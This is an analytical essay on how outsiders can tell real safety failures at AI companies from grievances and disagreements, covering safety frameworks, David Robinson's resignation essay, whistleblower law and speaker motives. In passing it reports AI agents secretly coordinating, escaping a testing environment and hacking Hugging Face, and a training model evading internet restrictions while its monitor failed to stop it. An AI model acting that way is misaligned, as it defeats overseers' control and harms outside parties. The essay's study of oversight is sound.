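# How outsiders can tell safety failures at AI companies from personal grievances and disagreements

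## Background on AI companies and the people who complain about them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees, and more often their former employees, regularly say in public that their company is unsafe. The company may deny the charge or, as OpenAI did with one departing adviser in 2024, wish the speaker well. These speakers are insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors or board members with first-hand knowledge of the company. Nearly everyone else who has to form an opinion, including journalists, legislators, customers and ordinary citizens, is an outsider, with no access to the company's systems, records or staff.

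### From training to release

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output fits an enormous body of text and other data. They then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions they want. Nobody fully knows what the resulting system can do until people test it, and the company's staff may use it for some time before customers do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this period into three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model can reach. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. During external deployment, OpenAI releases it to outside people and organisations. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training,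 when it is least sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment itself as the model gains wider access. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* describes alignment as the field concerned with making sure powerful AI does what humans intend. Researchers also use the word for the property itself, so a "misaligned" model is one that pursues something other than what humans intend.

A model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an OpenAI testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a major AI platform. According to NDTV, outside investigators found that these agents belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had secretly coordinated. So a complaint about what happens inside a company can concern a present danger to other people, even if the model is never released.

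### Who makes the safety decisions

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do at given levels of danger. Anthropic and Meta each have one, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges borrowing from both. The bodies involved and their powers differ between companies, so OpenAI's process is only an example here.

The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model meets the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical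 model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

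Testing teams supply the first evidence. They run automated tests whose scores serve as a proxy for the dangerous ability, and they decide in advance which score would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Staff therefore also use outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The company then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

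The evidence then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and may recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. If leadership accepts the remaining risk, the company documents its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It publishes details of its assessment in a system card, a document released with the model that describes the tests, the risks found and the safeguards.

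These rules leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Executives may reject the advisory group's recommendation under the framework, so a complaint that "leadership overruled the safety team" can be true even if the company followed its procedure. OpenAI's post of November 2026 adds that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, and outsiders cannot tell from that wording which ones the group saw. The companion framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the older text. An insider's claim that a model poses a catastrophic risk could therefore meet one document's threshold but not the other's.

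### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can read a company's frameworks, system cards and incident reports, and they can test any model it releases publicly. Only the tests are independent of what the company chooses to write down. At OpenAI, staff first decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, then how severe it is, and then whether any law obliges the company to report it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation in a new lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, only a small share of the incidents made the news.

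Outsiders cannot see the full results of internal tests, the advisory group's recommendations, or executives' reasons for following or rejecting them. They also cannot examine models that the company has not released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on public disclosure in 2024. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what developers do to reduce them, and 15 percent for effects after release. Little law compelled disclosure at the time, so the scores reflect the companies' habits more than their present duties.

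Accounts can differ even on simple factual questions, such as how long OpenAI spent on safety tests before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. Sources familiar with the matter said the company's staff spent nine days, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to various versions of the model for several months. Neither account shows whether the tests were good enough, but both could be accurate, since the red-teamers may have received early versions months before launch while staff rushed the tests of the final one.

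The company's structure is just as hard to establish. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) took this to mean that the Preparedness team was gone. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to research leaders for each area who all report to the head of safety. TNW and OpenAI may well be describing the same arrangement, but they disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. An outsider can't learn from either statement whether the work suffered.

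Some outside specialists now have more access. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work with access to its internal systems. The access has limits that bear directly on insiders' complaints. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish a finding that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, as reported in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that it expects to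 deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

### The people who complain

The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave the standard academic definition of whistleblowing in 1985. They defined it as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. Disclosures at AI companies often concern a danger where no law has been broken, so a workable definition has to be an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

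Many public complaints fall outside even this wider version. When Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for human-level AI, left OpenAI in October 2024, he objected to the company's limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that AI companies in general do not by default give safety the attention it deserves. His post listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who had commented on drafts. Brundage knew the company well and was complaining about safety, but he revealed no hidden practice, and OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was excited to learn from his future work. Outsiders learn even less from resignations without a statement. Meyer includes the departures of Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, both senior figures at OpenAI, in a run of exits "explicitly or likely" related to safety, but "likely" is a reporter's inference about motives.

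Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies may call a source a disgruntled employee where the press says whistleblower. It also argues that insiders are probably the only way the public could learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. That seems right for deliberations and unreleased models, but less so for promises that outsiders can check. For example, they can see when a company fails to publish a promised system card.

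The insiders the public hears from are also unrepresentative. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee described a lax approach to safety at an unnamed company, and another thought the containment measures at their own company were inadequate. Many of those who shared concerns spoke anonymously because they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Outsiders therefore hear named complaints mostly from people who have left and whose knowledge is going out of date, while people with current knowledge give statements that nobody can trace to a company or check. There are exceptions. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September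 2026, key colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his view, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

This chronology is partial. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google became public in December 2020. Ed Newton-Rex left Stability AI in November 2023, the month of the OpenAI board dispute. The unnamed employees in the Gladstone study came next, in March 2024. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the year of a public row over the company's exit agreements, and Suchir Balaji and Miles Brundage spoke out that October. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported public departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week. Alex Turner announced his resignation from Google DeepMind in July 2026, and Coxon announced his from Anthropic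 in September. David Robinson left OpenAI in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In November more than two dozen unnamed sources told the news site Axios about divisions over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider who hears a public complaint but has no inside access must decide what to believe and, separately, what to do. For example, a legislator who thinks a claim is probably false may still have good reason to demand the documents that would settle it.

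If outsiders ignore a true warning, they may have no later chance to correct the mistake. OpenAI's own criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely include harm that is immediate or can't feasibly be repaired. The insider who gave the warning has also permanently lost influence, and colleagues who watched may decide to keep quiet. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly, and sometimes quit and speak out, because events move too fast to wait for governments. He is concerned with the harm of delay and doesn't offer a way to tell which objections are sound.

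Acting on a false warning also harms people. A needless halt keeps a useful model from the people it would have helped, and the accusation damages the reputations of staff who did their jobs properly. Regulators have few investigators, so following up a false warning leaves fewer of them to look into real failures. Executives fear that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, a fear that is reasonable in Transformer's view. False alarms also make the next true warning easier to dismiss.

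A little arithmetic helps to compare the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true, $M$ the harm that a given action would prevent if it is true, and $F$ the cost of taking that action if it is false. Acting is the better bet when $pM > (1-p)F$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

How likely a claim must be to justify acting on it depends on the action. If needlessly asking a company for its test results would do a hundredth of the harm the request could prevent, the request makes sense at any probability above about 1 percent. If needlessly blocking a release would do half the harm the block could prevent, the claim has to be more than 33 percent likely. These figures are illustrative, and real ones are scarce. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Stern Review on climate change, which could compare possible losses of 5 percent of yearly output with a cost of about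 1 percent for acting. For frontier AI, they report that experts disagree on how likely severe harms are.

A careless or dishonest speaker can also skew the formula's result, because outsiders often take their estimate of $M$ from the complaint itself. If the alleged catastrophe is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero and any rumour seems to justify any action. Outsiders therefore need grounds for $M$ that do not come from the speaker, such as the danger level the company assigned to the model, and they have to estimate $p$ from something other than how frightening the claim is.

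## Safety failures, grievances and disagreements defined

Most complaints contain several claims, and some may be true while others are false or can't be settled by evidence, so an outsider can't sensibly assign one probability to the whole complaint. An engineer might write in one post that her company skipped a safety test, that her manager denied her a promotion, and that nobody should build machines smarter than people. Evidence about the promotion does little to show whether the company skipped the test, and evidence about either doesn't help answer whether people should build such machines.

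A safety failure occurs when a system or process creates or hides a risk of harm, or breaks a safety rule or promise. A defect that the company announces is as much a safety failure as one that an employee leaks. A grievance is a complaint about how the company treated the speaker or a colleague, for example over pay, dismissal, status or credit. A disagreement about risk or values is a dispute that would remain even if both sides agreed on what the company did.

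These categories can overlap. If a company fires a tester for reporting a dangerous result, the tester has a grievance. The firing is also a safety failure if it keeps the result from the people who decide on the release. Calling a complaint a grievance doesn't imply that it is petty or false.

A complaint contains a disagreement if the two sides would still have something to argue about after the company conceded every factual statement in it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superintelligent systems, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities". Fortune (2024) reported that he ended his posts by urging staff to "ship" the cultural change he thought OpenAI needed. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's records could show how much the team got, but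 the disagreement about what the company's priorities should have been would remain.

The three labels apply to claims rather than people, because one person can make all three kinds. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Her dispute over the dismissal is a grievance, and her objection to the erotica is, based on what is publicly known, a disagreement. Whether OpenAI fired her fairly does not determine whether it was right about the erotica.

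Counting resignations does not separate safety failures from grievances and disagreements. Tech Brew (2026) treated a cluster of exits as a sign of a bigger ethical problem in the industry, although two of those who left, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba of xAI, had posted friendly farewells.

### Splitting a complaint into claims

Before calling a complaint a safety failure, a grievance or a disagreement, an outsider has to break it into single statements and ask what would show each one to be true or false. Nearly everything insiders say falls into five types. The examples in the table are invented.

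| Type of claim | Example | What would show it true or false | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | "The monitor did not stop the model." | Logs, incident reports, other witnesses | Safety failure, if the fact creates or hides a risk |
| Alleged breach of a rule or promise | "They released the model before the required tests." | The text in force on that date, and a record of what the company did | Safety failure |
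| Estimate of risk | "There is a 10 percent chance of disaster this year." | Experiments, past frequencies, the forecaster's record over many forecasts | Disagreement |
| Judgement of value | "No company should take this risk for profit." | Nothing settles it, but evidence can undermine the facts it relies on | Disagreement |
| Account of personal treatment | "They fired me because I objected." | Dates, messages, personnel files, treatment of comparable colleagues | Grievance |

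An alleged breach needs evidence of both what the company did and what the rule required, while a statement of fact about the company's conduct needs only the first. The speaker may describe the conduct correctly but misread the rule, or rely on a version that the company has since replaced. Even a breach that is harmless in itself, such as publishing a report a day late, counts as a safety failure under the definition, because outsiders rely on the rules when they can't see the systems.

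Estimates of risk are harder to check because one outcome tells us so little. Suppose that one insider puts the chance of a disaster this year at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and an outsider finds them equally credible. If the year passes safely, the first insider had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99. The outsider's confidence in the first should fall only to

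$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.99}\approx 0.48,$$

which is hardly a change from 0.50. A quiet year therefore doesn't refute a warning of this sort. Nor does it give the person who made the warning much credit for caution, and a claim that survives almost any result is weak grounds for action until somebody ties it to something testable.

Accounts of personal treatment can be just as hard to check, because the company holds the records. When OpenAI parted with three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, objected that it hadn't disclosed enough, since in his view everything depended on what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled (爱范儿, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). Without that detail, an outsider can't tell whether there was a serious leak or the company was using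 its policies as a pretext.

### David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Nobody can check the title's claim as worded, but the essay makes several types of claims.

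The plainest claim in the essay is about a monitor. OpenAI had itself reported that a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. According to 爱范儿's account of the essay, the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, which OpenAI had designed it to do. This is a factual claim about a safety failure. Anyone with the system's logs could settle it, and OpenAI's own report is already strong evidence, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* calls the device a failed "kill switch", which could suggest that staff pressed a button and nothing happened. That would be a more serious fault, because when only the automatic stop fails, people may still be able to end the run by hand. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*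 reports that OpenAI replied to the essay by saying it was improving real-time monitoring to catch problem behaviour earlier in training.

Robinson also wrote that in his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or the control of financial risk. This is a factual claim, but only about the people he met. OpenAI could refute the broader claim that it employs no such people by naming one, but that wouldn't refute Robinson's statement, because he might never have met that person. Even the broader claim wouldn't amount to a safety failure without evidence that the lack of such experience creates a risk. An investigator could look for that evidence by asking whether a routine practice in aviation, such as testing each backup separately, would have exposed the fault in the monitor.

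His main argument concerns OpenAI's method of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays both statements from TechCrunch. The first is nearly true by definition, because learning by trial and error involves errors. People in aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know from disasters, as Tom's Hardware points out. It is therefore more useful to compare how often and how badly each method fails, which can't be judged from the fact that failures are guaranteed. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* describes his alternative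 as proving beforehand that a system can be controlled. That would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to do it.

Whether the failures are growing is a factual question, which a dated list of incidents ranked by severity would answer if it allowed for changes in how hard the company was looking. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about rogue agent activity, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, and that number may partly reflect a closer search since July. Robinson's best-known example, the attack on Hugging Face, only partly supports his argument. The model involved was unreleased, so a policy of releasing models and then fixing them can't have caused the attack by itself. The attack is better evidence of a loose attitude to testing, which may be what he means by trial and error.

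Robinson called such incidents "typical of the industry", given how quickly and flexibly people work. This is a factual claim about how companies compare, and testing it would require incident rates from several companies that count incidents in the same way. Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error turned off some of its protections, so OpenAI is not alone, but admissions from two companies don't establish what is typical. If Robinson is right, the charge in his headline is a little weaker, because a fault common across the industry isn't good evidence about one company's culture.

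Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear reactor meltdown. This is an estimate, because historians can count the damage from past meltdowns but have no record of a loss of control over AI. The estimate covers severity and doesn't include a probability. For that he turned to Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that fast progress brings a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. So Robinson and at least one director agree on much of the danger. If they still differ, it is over what the company should do about it.

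In the sentence that most newspapers quoted, Robinson wrote that his former colleagues are smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) adds that he thinks the situation requires "something much closer to perfection the first time". This is largely a value judgement. Even if OpenAI opened all its records, the two sides might still disagree about how much care is enough, because more care means slower releases and they may differ on how much delay is acceptable. Evidence can still affect the judgement. For example, going without redundant safeguards would be harder to defend if they turned out to require little time or money.

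In the passages of his letter that the press quoted, Robinson doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework. He says instead that people should look deeper than specific rules and talk about culture. He helped write the framework and would have been unusually well placed to notice a breach, so the missing accusation is some evidence that he knew of no blatant one. It is weak evidence, because an insider may have legal reasons to leave such a charge out. The quoted passages also contain no complaint about his own treatment. He said he left because the speed of work made it nearly impossible to change direction from within. 爱范儿 reports that one reader on X wanted everyone who publishes such a letter to disclose their shareholdings, and Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* notes that he disclosed hiring a public relations firm. Neither point is relevant to whether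 the monitor stopped the model.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI is also tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. The statement about pauses is factual, and the recent record supports it. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI had by then paused training of its most advanced models and shelved its next release. The assurance about safe management is about as vague as Robinson's phrase about the level of care, and the monitor's failure is evidence that OpenAI fell short of it at least once. In its reply, OpenAI doesn't dispute any of Robinson's facts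 or address his point about staff from other industries. What remains between them is mostly a disagreement about how much risk to accept, along with a safety failure that OpenAI had already acknowledged.

### Where US law draws the line

American judges have had to separate dangers from disagreements for decades, because a federal employee's job can depend on the answer. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, so it protects nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic, although California used a close variant of its wording in a 2025 law on frontier AI. Under the act, an agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what he or she reasonably believes is evidence of any of the following:

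- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

In 2012 Congress explicitly excluded from protection any communication about a policy decision that lawfully uses an official's discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication shows one of the wrongs on that list. An employee who criticises a lawful policy therefore keeps the law's protection if they give evidence of danger or wrongdoing, but not if they only argue that another policy would be better.

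A Senate committee illustrated the idea in 1978, when Congress first wrote the phrase about danger into law. The committee said the law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency wasn't doing enough for the environment.

The courts use a stricter test for gross mismanagement than for danger. In White v. Department of the Air Force (2004), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not dispute that it was a mistake. Few decisions at AI companies would meet that test, since experts disagree about nearly all of them. But in 2008 the same court refused to apply the test to warnings of danger to the public, so a person who reports a danger may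 be protected even if reasonable people disagree about it.

That 2008 ruling came in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told the Washington Post that she had too few officers. The Baltimore-Washington Parkway, she said, often had two officers on patrol where the recommended number was four, and traffic accidents there had increased. The Department of the Interior later dismissed her. One could read her statements as a manager's ordinary complaint about her budget, but in Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2010) the Federal Circuit held that they disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The court gave three factors for deciding such cases:

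1. The likelihood of harm. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify.
2. The timing of the harm. A harm that is likely soon makes for a more specific danger than one in the distant future.
3. The nature of the harm, meaning how bad the consequences could be.

Likelihood and timing determine whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm determines whether it is substantial. The statute requires both.

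### The Chambers factors and AI

Suppose an insider at an AI company reported that the automatic shutdown had failed during a training run, nobody had repaired it, and the next run would start on Monday with a model able to break into well-protected computers. There is evidence that harm is likely, because the shutdown has already failed once and models have already attacked outside systems. The harm could come within days. Its nature depends on the target, since an attack on a software company's files may not endanger public health or safety. Robinson's essay describes a clearer case, in which agents hold a hospital's computer systems for ransom. A warning with these details would have a good chance under the three factors, and it closely resembles the engineer's report about the cooling system.

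The claim that an AI company isn't careful enough specifies no harm or date and gives no basis for estimating a likelihood. It resembles the environmental employee's complaint and would almost certainly fail to meet the factors. But the factors determine who gets protection against punishment, not whether a claim is false, so an outsider judging whether a claim is true shouldn't treat a failure to meet them as evidence against it.

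The factors work less well when a danger can be described specifically but has no precedent. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That harm would be extreme and fairly near, but its likelihood is hard to establish. Chambers could point to past accidents on a particular road, whereas there are no past cases of humanity losing control of its machines to count. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and Formosa Deportiva reports that Anthropic has put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Critics in the same report say such figures are unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. A judge could call the danger speculative without deciding whether it is real.

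The reasonable-belief requirement would help the insider somewhat. It depends on what a disinterested observer with the insider's knowledge could conclude, and an employer that publishes a risk estimate above 10 percent can hardly call a similar estimate from its staff unreasonable. But a shared estimate doesn't make the danger specific, because it doesn't identify a system or process that anyone could inspect.

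Keeping the factors separate creates a second fault. A court would easily accept a danger with a 90 percent chance of killing 10 people this year but might reject one with a 1 percent chance of killing a million as improbable, even though the expected deaths are 9 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Judges could give more weight to the nature of the harm, but the Chambers court linked that factor only to whether a danger is substantial, so the extra weight can't readily make up for a lack of specificity.

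The court's timing factor is also a problem because it concerns when the harm will occur, while a decision about prevention depends on the last date when anyone can still stop it. If Robinson is right that there may be no second attempt after a loss of control, that date could come years before the harm, perhaps at the start of an ordinary training run.

Dropping the likelihood factor for very large harms would let any employee win protection for any dispute by predicting extinction, and judges would have to rule on forecasts that divide the experts. It seems better to ask the insider to identify a present defect that makes the feared event more likely, such as a shutdown mechanism that doesn't work or a test that the model can distinguish from ordinary use. A court can apply all three factors to that defect, and an outsider can ask the company about it directly. But this approach could fail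 an insider who sincerely fears a kind of system that nobody yet understands well enough to find its defects.

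## Whether the speaker's motive matters

A company can respond to a complaint without disputing any of its facts by pointing out that it fired the person who complained, or that the person now wants money. Motive does affect what people say, so this response deserves consideration, but the people who use it usually leave out some of the premises it needs.

### The argument from resentment

In everyday form the argument is "this person is disgruntled, so the claim is unreliable". Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

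1. The speaker resents the company.
2. The resentment comes from something other than the alleged failure or the company's reaction to the report.
3. People who resent a company are more likely than others to make false or exaggerated claims about it.
4. The claim has no support except the speaker's word.
5. Therefore the claim is less likely to be true than if someone without the resentment had made it.

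Even if every premise holds, the conclusion only gives outsiders a reason to lower their confidence. It doesn't show that the claim is false.

A speaker's resentment is often easy to show, for example when she has sued over her dismissal, but its origin is harder to establish. Suppose an engineer reports that her team skipped a safety test, her manager takes her off the project, and she goes to a newspaper. By then she is angry, but only because of how the company treated her report. If managers punish true reports as often as false ones, her anger is no evidence against what she says. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all have tried an official channel before they approach the media or legislators. People whom a company has ignored that many times are likely to resent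 it, whether or not they were right.

Resentment may lead people to exaggerate, but it also makes them more willing to speak up. A contented employee who knows about a skipped safety test may keep quiet to protect colleagues or the value of their shares in the company. Some true claims therefore reach the public only because somebody was angry enough to make them. Nobody has good figures on how much these two effects offset each other at AI companies.

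A speaker's motive matters least when there are documents. If a fired engineer hands over a log showing that a monitor didn't stop a model, the entries would be the same if a satisfied colleague had copied them. Her motive still matters a little, because she could have forged the log or picked one damaging message out of thousands. The company can show a forgery by producing the original, and an outsider should ask for the messages before and after the damaging one to check for selection.

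The speaker's motive does matter when the only evidence is their testimony. Someone describing a private conversation chooses the words and the context, and can turn "we should test less" into "testing is pointless" without feeling that this is a lie. Motive is also a reason to doubt words like "reckless" and guesses about what a manager intended. When the speaker gains from exaggeration, an outsider might accept that the conversation took place and suspend judgement on the exact words. How much weight the testimony deserves depends on how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, which is called the likelihood ratio.

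### Companies, rivals, litigants and funders

A company's denial also comes from people with motives. Executives own shares, want to recruit, and may expect a lawsuit. Their spokespeople mostly repeat what managers told them and saw nothing themselves. If outsiders are skeptical when a fired engineer calls a company reckless, they have the same reason to be skeptical when a company about to sell shares calls itself rigorous. But the company has the records, while the engineer may have lost access to them on the day she left. A company that offers only its word has usually chosen to withhold them. Privacy law or a pending case can be an honest reason to do so, but in general missing documents count more against the company than against the engineer.

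When a US federal employee claims to have been punished for whistleblowing, judges already weigh three factors from Carr v. Social Security Administration (1999): how strong the agency's evidence for the punishment was, how strong a motive its officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

Rivals and litigants who repeat a claim have their own motives and often add no new evidence. When xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and stealing its trade secrets, OpenAI (2025) replied in a court filing that a former xAI finance employee had left because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity there. It cited an arbitration demand that the employee himself had filed. The allegation therefore appeared in two legal documents but came from only one witness, whom a competitor had chosen to publicise. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI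 Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge dismissed xAI's suit because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI misappropriated its secrets. That ruling has no bearing on whether xAI broke the law, so it doesn't support the employee's allegation.

Litigants can also choose good evidence for self-interested reasons. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes a suit in which nonprofit groups ask a court to block five companies from developing AI models. The groups cite the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 suggested a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes. Anyone can check whether Amodei said this, whatever the groups' motive, but their motive is a reason to look at what they left out, such as what he thinks would lower the risk.

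Elon Musk helped to found and finance OpenAI, later set up xAI as what he said would be a safer alternative, and sued OpenAI for straying from its mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes. Musk's commercial interest as a rival was a good reason to look for evidence beyond his word, but it didn't justify ignoring OpenAI's founding documents. Similarly, when donors pay for a critic's legal help or salary, their support shows that they want people to hear the claim. It adds to the evidence only if they checked the claim before they paid.

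### Motives in 30 well-known cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivates whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours per case reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields for each. They recorded a motive only where they found evidence of one, so most of their figures are minimums.

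At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87 percent) appeared to have some moral motive, and the other four cases were unclear. Eight (27 percent) had a financial motive, but money could have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. At least ten (a third) appeared to bear a grudge, and the evidence was unclear for nine more. Organisations retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers and unjustly fired 20 to 30 percent.

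The figure for moral motives is the most doubtful, since whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled and reporters like stories about heroes. Beri and Baker say they allowed for this by comparing several points of view in each case. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who reported drug companies under a law that entitled them to a share of any money recovered. The main motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. So a possible reward doesn't rule out a moral motive, though people tend to describe their own motives favorably.

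The data on grudges count against the argument from resentment. An investigator who dismissed every complaint from a person with a grudge would have missed at least a third of these 30 successful cases. The percentages don't separate old grudges from resentment caused by retaliation. Half of the 30 people first reported outside the organisation, which conflicts slightly with the account in Transformer. A reporter who mostly meets people at the end of a long process may see an unusual group, but a sample drawn from a list of famous names is also unusual.

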